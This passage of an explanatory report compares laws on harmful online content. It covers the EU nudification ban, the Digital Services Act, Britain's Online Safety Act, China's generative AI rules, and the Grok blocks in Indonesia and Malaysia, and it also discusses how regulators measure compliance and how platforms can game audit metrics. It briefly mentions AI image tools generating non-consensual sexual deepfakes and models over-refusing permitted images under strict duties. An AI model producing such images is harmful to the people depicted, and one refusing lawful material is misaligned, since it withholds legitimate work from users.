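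Estimates of the illegal market vary widely. The market intelligence firm Yield Sec, cited by Peigné and Portocarrero, attributes 71% of the EU's online gambling revenue in 2024 to illegal operators. For Britain, Halvorsen reports research that puts the use of illegal sites at 1%. The two figures are hard to compare because they cover different places and one measures revenue, a large share of which can come from a few heavy gamblers. The British figure suggests that few people use illegal sites when most advertising by licensed firms is lawful, but neither figure shows what people would do if that advertising were banned.

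Both sides could be right about the direction of the effects. Suppose 100,000 people use licensed sites and 5,000 use illegal ones. After a ban, 10,000 customers of licensed sites stop gambling and 2,000 switch to illegal sites. As the industry warned, more people now use illegal sites (7,000, an increase of 40%), but the total number of gamblers falls by 10,000.

Whether the ban reduces harm depends on how much worse illegal sites are. If an illegal site does k times as much harm per customer as a licensed one, total harm goes from 100,000 + 5,000k to 88,000 + 7,000k, so the ban reduces harm if k is below 6. If only 1,000 people stopped gambling and 2,000 switched, it would reduce harm only if k were below 1.5. Evaluating the ban therefore requires measuring how many people stop and how many switch.

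Researchers could estimate both by comparing changes in a country that restricts gambling adverts with changes in a similar country that keeps them. Australia's new rules offer a partial opportunity to do this, but only if someone measures the use of illegal gambling sites there before January.

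## What do laws require, and can compliance be measured?

Laws on harmful content differ in how much they leave companies to decide. Some ban a specific product or act. The EU, for example, has a new ban on AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes. Other laws, such as the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, rely mainly on requiring companies to assess and reduce the risks of their services. A third kind lists broad categories of content that nobody may publish, and China's rules for generative AI start from such a list.

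### A ban defined by body parts

The nudification ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Before then, EU law dealt with sexual deepfakes only indirectly, as breaches of privacy or transparency rules. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the ban through the European Parliament, said there was a perceived gap in the law (Euronews, 2026).

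The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers realistic images, video or audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It lists the intimate parts, such as genitals and exposed buttocks, so a reviewer can check a picture against the list. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material.

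A company that supplies an AI system breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards could include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts and outputs, and acting on reports of misuse. An organisation that uses someone else's system breaks the ban only if it uses the system to make such material.

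| Case | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| An app sold for undressing people in photos | Yes |
| A general image generator that readily undresses people and has no safeguards | Yes |
| The same generator with up-to-date safeguards, which a stranger removes by retraining it | Probably not, for the supplier |
| A virtual fitting room that exposes no intimate parts | No |
| An editor that brightens an existing nude photo | No |
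| A realistic fake of a politician in lingerie | Not if it exposes none of the listed parts |

The last case has already happened. Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, writes that fake pictures of Italy's prime minister in lingerie had returned the issue to the headlines. The complaints about Grok in January 2026 included pictures of women in bikinis, according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). The ban may therefore miss some of the images that led people to call for it. Soares also quotes a researcher on fake pictures of Muslim women without their hijabs, which the women may experience as a serious violation even though no listed body part is visible.

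The AI Act's definition of a deployer, the person or organisation using an AI system, excludes private, non-professional use. Criminal law therefore apparently covers a teenager who uses an AI tool at home to create a fake nude image from a classmate's photo, while the AI Act applies to the company that supplied the tool.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) points out that for small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €140 million, but a nudification start-up with a turnover of €1 million could pay no more than €70,000. The makers of specialist apps, the ban's most obvious targets, may therefore face the smallest fines, although regulators could also take their apps off the EU market.

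It is too early to judge enforcement. In June only eight member states had chosen an authority to enforce the AI Act, according to Soares, and an official at Luxembourg's data protection authority said it could not act until parliament passed a national law. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the act in August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the nudification ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so companies must obey the ban before they know how the Commission will interpret it.

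The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) explains to police the criminal offences Britain has created for making or supplying these tools. Minnesota banned companies from letting users create realistic images of intimate body parts that the original photo doesn't show. The law took effect on 1 August, but a federal appeals court has blocked it, according to The Jakarta Post's *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

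### Making platforms assess their own risks

The Digital Services Act relies on EU and national law to define illegal content, but also lists wider "systemic risks", including harm to minors, threats to free expression and gender-based violence. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess these risks every year, take reasonable steps to reduce them and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine these platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

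The Commission issued its first fine under the act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of adverts and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. The Commission could establish these breaches without proving that X had done too little about harmful content, which would have been much harder. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* describes the same obstacle to research, as X consistently refused the organisation access to data while it was studying nudification tools.

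Britain's Online Safety Act lists the content that Parliament considers harmful to children, and the regulator, Ofcom, writes codes of practice for handling it. The most serious group covers pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Under codes in force since July 2025, riskier services should keep content that probably belongs to this group out of children's recommendations and give less prominence to a second group, which includes bullying and violent content. Gambling is in neither group, so a platform could follow these measures exactly and still recommend the casino clip to a 15-year-old.

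Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It opened an investigation into X over Grok's images in January 2026, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Two months earlier it had fined the operator of a nudification site £50,000 for lacking age checks, which keep children from using the site but don't protect the people in the pictures.

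A duty to assess risk, like a broad standard in a content policy, can cover products that lawmakers didn't foresee. But the company makes the first assessment of its own risks. For example, a platform that has never measured how often children see gambling clips can truthfully report that it has no evidence of a problem.

### China's broad lists

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that, among other things, incites subversion, damages the country's image, undermines social stability or is obscene. The measures don't define these terms.

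Separate Chinese government rules, in force since March 2020, cover online content in general. They list gambling as a kind of illegal content. They also include what amounts to a demotion rule for borderline content. Platforms must resist some legal material, including exaggerated headlines, "vulgar" content and improper comments about natural disasters, and keep it off home pages and trending lists.

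In China, a company that finds forbidden output must stop generating it, delete it, adjust the model and report to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Penalties mostly come from other laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections and suspend the service. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration reported that a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 items.

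Chinese officials have turned the broad list into numerical tests. Technical requirements published in February 2024, which a national standard has since replaced, divided it into 31 risks. A provider had to write at least 2,000 test questions, put at least 1,000 of them to its model and find at least 90% of the answers acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and at most 5% of a set of permitted ones. Neither the EU nor Britain sets pass marks like these, and few laws anywhere limit how often a model may refuse permitted questions.

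| Law | Who defines the category | Main duty | Penalty | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban | EU lawmakers | Don't supply tools for this purpose, and add safeguards to others | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | In force only since 2 December |
| Digital Services Act | EU and national lawmakers | Assess and reduce risks | Up to 6% of turnover | €120 million fine for X |
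| Online Safety Act | Parliament, with codes from Ofcom | Assess risks and protect children | Up to £18 million or 10% of revenue | Investigation of X and some fines |
| China's generative AI measures | Government regulators | Prevent listed content, pass an assessment and register | Fines under other laws, or suspension | Campaigns against thousands of products |

### Why Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok

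Indonesia was one of two governments that responded to the same images by blocking the whole chatbot. It cut off access to Grok on 10 January 2026, according to INP Polri's *Communication Ministry Temporarily Cuts Access to Grok AI to Protect the Public* (2026), a police news report. In a statement carried by the state news agency ANTARA, the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. VOI's *Komdigi Speaks Out on the Abuse of AI Grok in X* reports that the ministry's initial inquiry had found that Grok lacked adequate measures to stop people from turning photos into pornography.

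Malaysia followed a day later. Its regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, had sent notices on 3 and 8 January to X and to xAI, the company that develops Grok, demanding effective technical safeguards. X's replies relied mainly on users to report bad images, which the regulator judged did not address risks built into the tool's design, according to the statement quoted in The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026). The national news agency, Bernama, carried the same explanation. The regulator then ordered internet providers to block Grok's website and app, according to Newswav's *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026).

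Both governments called their blocks temporary and lifted them within about three weeks. The episode seems to have changed Grok only partly. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation still found explicit AI-generated images on the service.

Neither Malaysia nor Indonesia had a law aimed at nudification, so each used a general one. Malaysia cited Section 233 of its communications act, which covers obscene, indecent and grossly offensive content. Indonesia relied on a 2020 ministerial regulation, according to VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*. That regulation also forbids content that causes public unrest. Both laws therefore cover much more than fake nudes of real women, which few people would object to stopping.

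### Vague categories and easy loopholes

Indonesia's more recent takedowns are the kind that worry defenders of free expression. *Monitoring figures on social media takedowns in Indonesia* (2026) reports that two Indonesian groups, SAFEnet and Remotivi, counted 127 social media items that platforms had restricted or removed by 8 November. The groups attributed 94 of them to requests from the communications ministry, which had also blocked Grok. A fuller Chinese version, *印尼社群內容下架的監測統計與通訊部的回應* (2026), adds that 32 of the 127 items criticised the president and another 32 criticised officials or the government. Some posts complained about the response to forest fires, and one mourned animals that had died in a fire.

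The count includes only takedowns that people chose to report, so it can't show what share of the ministry's requests concern criticism. An official said the ministry could not yet confirm which 94 cases were counted, admitted that mistakes were possible and offered to compare records. The groups want the ministry to state the legal basis of each request. The Constitutional Court ruled in September that the government must give notice before cutting off access.

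Officials can abuse a vague law, but a company that fears a fine may also remove lawful content without being asked. If a possible fine makes a miss nine times as costly as a false flag, the removal threshold in the cost formula given earlier falls to 0.1, and the platform will remove posts that are almost 90% likely to be lawful. A vague definition makes this worse because the platform can rarely be sure that a post falls outside it.

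Regulators answer that narrow categories are easy to avoid. If the EU had banned only apps intended for nudification, a developer could have avoided the ban just by renaming its app a photo editor. Enforcement against individual apps has a similar weakness. AlgorithmWatch reports nudification apps to the companies that distribute them, and some have reappeared shortly after removal. *Instagram, Facebook ran AI 'nudify' ads from China, NGO says* (The Star, 2026) reports a non-profit's findings that Facebook and Instagram showed thousands of adverts for such apps through an advertising partner in China, although Meta's own rules forbid them.

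This disagreement is partly about what a law leaves vague, which can be the content it forbids or how hard a company must try to prevent that content. Vague content categories put speakers at risk because they can't tell what they may publish, whereas a vague duty of care puts the risk first on the company, which can afford lawyers. The EU's ban defines the content in anatomical detail but requires only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, a standard that regulators can reinterpret as evasion tactics change. The EU justifies the ban's interference with free expression partly on the grounds that it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who did not consent.

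Combining a precise definition with a looser duty seems the best of the options here, though it won't prevent every wrongful restriction. A company that must "reliably prevent" fake nudes may refuse all images of bare skin, including a drawing of a breast examination that the law permits. A vague duty therefore needs a check on over-refusal as well as on harm. Gambling promotion could be regulated the same way, with a precise list of what counts as promotion and a looser duty to stop people from getting around it.

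### How would a regulator know?

Regulators usually judge compliance from four kinds of evidence. Each measures something different, so a company can appear compliant on one and fail on another.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence in a random sample | How much harmful content people see | Small groups who see far more than average |
| Test accounts or test prompts | How a system responds to chosen behaviour | How many real users behave that way |
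| Transparency reports | How often a company acts | How much it failed to find |
| Appeals and user reports | Individual mistakes | People who never complain |

Prevalence comes closest to measuring exposure, but measuring it for rare content requires very large samples. Suppose 0.10% of views on a platform break a rule. A random sample of 10,000 views would contain about 10 violations, but could easily contain anywhere from 5 to 16 by chance. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 0.10% to 0.08%, reviewers would have to label about 350,000 views from before the change and as many from after it. A regulator that lets the company do the labelling also has to trust the company's judgements.

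Test accounts avoid that dependence because outsiders can run them without the company's help, as in the TikTok audits. For a generative system, the equivalent is a set of prompts. If 3,000 attempts to get a fake nude all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 images per million attempts. The EU's ban does not specify how rare an outcome must be to count as "reliably" prevented. Testers can also need legal protection, because testing whether a model produces child abuse images may produce one. The EU's regulation allows such tests if national law provides a defence for them.

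China's pass mark is less firm than it looks. A model that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time has about a one-in-six chance of scoring at least 90% on a 1,000-question test. If a company could draw new questions and try five times, its chance of passing at least once would be roughly 60%. It could also write easy questions, because it used its own test bank.

Transparency reports mostly count what companies did. *‘Grading own homework’* (Mathai, 2026) reports that Indonesia leaves platforms to find and remove underage accounts themselves, and that they had blocked 4.8 million. The figure could reflect thorough checks or a very large number of underage users. To judge it, a regulator would need to know how many underage accounts remained, how many children had opened new ones and how many adults the platforms had locked out. China's figure of 960,000 removed items is hard to judge in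 the same way.

Appeals can reveal posts that were wrongly removed. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, and users appeal 50 of the removals and win 30. The platform wrongly removed at least 3% of the posts, but the true figure could be far higher because nobody appealed the other 950 removals. A low number of appeals might mean that decisions were good or that the appeal form was hard to find.

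Reports from users have similar limits. The Dutch regulator ACM says it needs reports before it can take enforcement action and that they help show where things go wrong. But reports can't show how often things go wrong, because many victims don't know that a picture exists. Malaysia's regulator had recorded only 17 reports and complaints about Grok when the minister described the block, which gives little indication of how many images Grok had made.

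### Showing the version that scores lowest

Once a regulator announces a metric, a company has a reason to improve it by whatever means is easiest. Ofcom has proposed that platforms collect safety metrics when they test changes to their recommenders, and has warned that users may manipulate ranking systems. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, ask what happens if the platform itself does the manipulating.

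Many harmful items exist in several versions. The same casino clip might appear with the caption "100 free spins tonight" or "Sunday with the lads", and a detector could score the first 0.90 and the second 0.12. If the regulator judges the platform by the average detector score of its recommendations, the platform can lower its average by recommending the second version, even though just as many people see the promotion.

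In Burnat and Davidson's model, the regulator sets an audit budget, which is the highest average score it will accept. Here the budget is 0.20. A made-up catalogue contains four harmless items and three harmful ones, each of which has an original and an altered version:

| Item | Score of original | Score of altered version | Repaired score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful item 1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
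| Harmful item 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Harmful item 3 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Four harmless items | 0.05 to 0.14 | No altered version | Unchanged |

If the regulator uses each version's own score, a platform can recommend only the altered version of item 1 and pass easily with an average score of 0.15, even though all of its recommendations are harmful.

Burnat and Davidson's repair puts all versions of an item in one group and gives every version the highest score in the group. Swapping captions then changes nothing. It also gives the regulator a guarantee. Every harmful recommendation now scores at least 0.85, so if a share H of recommendations is harmful, the average score must be at least 0.85 × H. To pass, that average can't exceed 0.20, and therefore:

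H ≤ 0.20 / 0.85 ≈ 0.235

At most 23.5% of the recommendations on a platform that passes can therefore be harmful. Without the repair, the lowest score of any harmful version is 0.10, and the same calculation gives a cap of 0.20 / 0.10 = 2.0, or 200%. That cap has no effect, because exposure can't exceed 100%.

Burnat and Davidson then calculated what a platform would recommend if it wanted as much engagement or other benefit as possible while still passing:

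| Scoring rule | Guaranteed cap | Harmful share the platform chose | Benefit to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version's own score | 2.0 | 100% | 0.820 |
| Average score in the group | 0.421 | 14.6% | 0.683 |
| Highest score in the group | 0.235 | 7.4% | 0.672 |

The actual share of harmful content under the repair is well below the cap because the scores of harmless items also count toward it. The platform's best mix was 7.4% of harmful item 1 and 92.6% of a harmless item that scored 0.14, which gives an average of 0.074 × 0.95 + 0.926 × 0.14 = 0.20. The repair reduced the platform's benefit by about 18%, so companies will probably prefer the original metric.

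Averaging the scores in each group would also stop the caption trick. But it would lower the score of a version the detector had already recognised as harmful, and the table shows that more harm gets through. Burnat and Davidson prove that using the highest score is the mildest repair that treats all versions alike and never lowers a score.

### When the repair fails

All of these results rely on invented data. In 500 randomly generated catalogues, the harmful share averaged 100% without the repair and 11.6% with it, but Burnat and Davidson had built every catalogue so that an altered version could slip past the detector. When they tried groups of sentences from a public hate-speech test, such as "I hate women" and "I despise women", the repair cut the harmful share from 47.2% to 17.2%, though the detector scores were still made up. Nobody has shown how much of this manipulation real platforms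 do or how the repair would work on a real feed.

A guarantee that no more than 23.5% of recommendations are harmful would be far too loose for most harms, even if it held perfectly. To lower that limit to 1%, the regulator would have to set the budget at 0.01 × 0.85 = 0.0085. Every harmless item in the catalogue scores at least 0.05, so even a completely harmless feed would exceed that budget. The method needs a detector that gives harmless content scores very close to zero.

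The guarantee also depends on the detector recognising at least one version of every harmful item. If casinos invent a promotion and the detector scores every version of it at 0.05 or less, the cap becomes 0.20 / 0.05 = 4. Burnat and Davidson recommend that auditors report such groups of versions separately as uncertified instead of including them in the overall figure. An auditor can do that only after finding the promotion by some other means.

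The model also assumes that the regulator has published the rules and that nobody can change them. In practice, a platform could lobby over which versions to group together, influence how annotators label content, or create a kind of version that the rules don't mention.

The hardest dispute may be about which versions of a piece of content are equivalent. A casino clip with its logo cropped out is still much the same promotion, but ten seconds of football cut from that clip may not be. If an auditor groups each version with the next small edit, a series of reasonable decisions can put a casino advert and ordinary match highlights in the same group. The highlights would then get the advert's score, and a platform could fail the audit for showing them.

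Splitting the groups more strictly avoids that mistake, but it can separate an altered advert from the original that gave it a high score. Burnat and Davidson allow for wrong labels by adding the largest possible error to the cap, so an error of 5 percentage points would raise a cap of 23.5% to 28.5%. Good average agreement among annotators isn't enough to establish the largest possible error, because even if they label 95 of 100 versions correctly, a platform can fill its feed with the other five.
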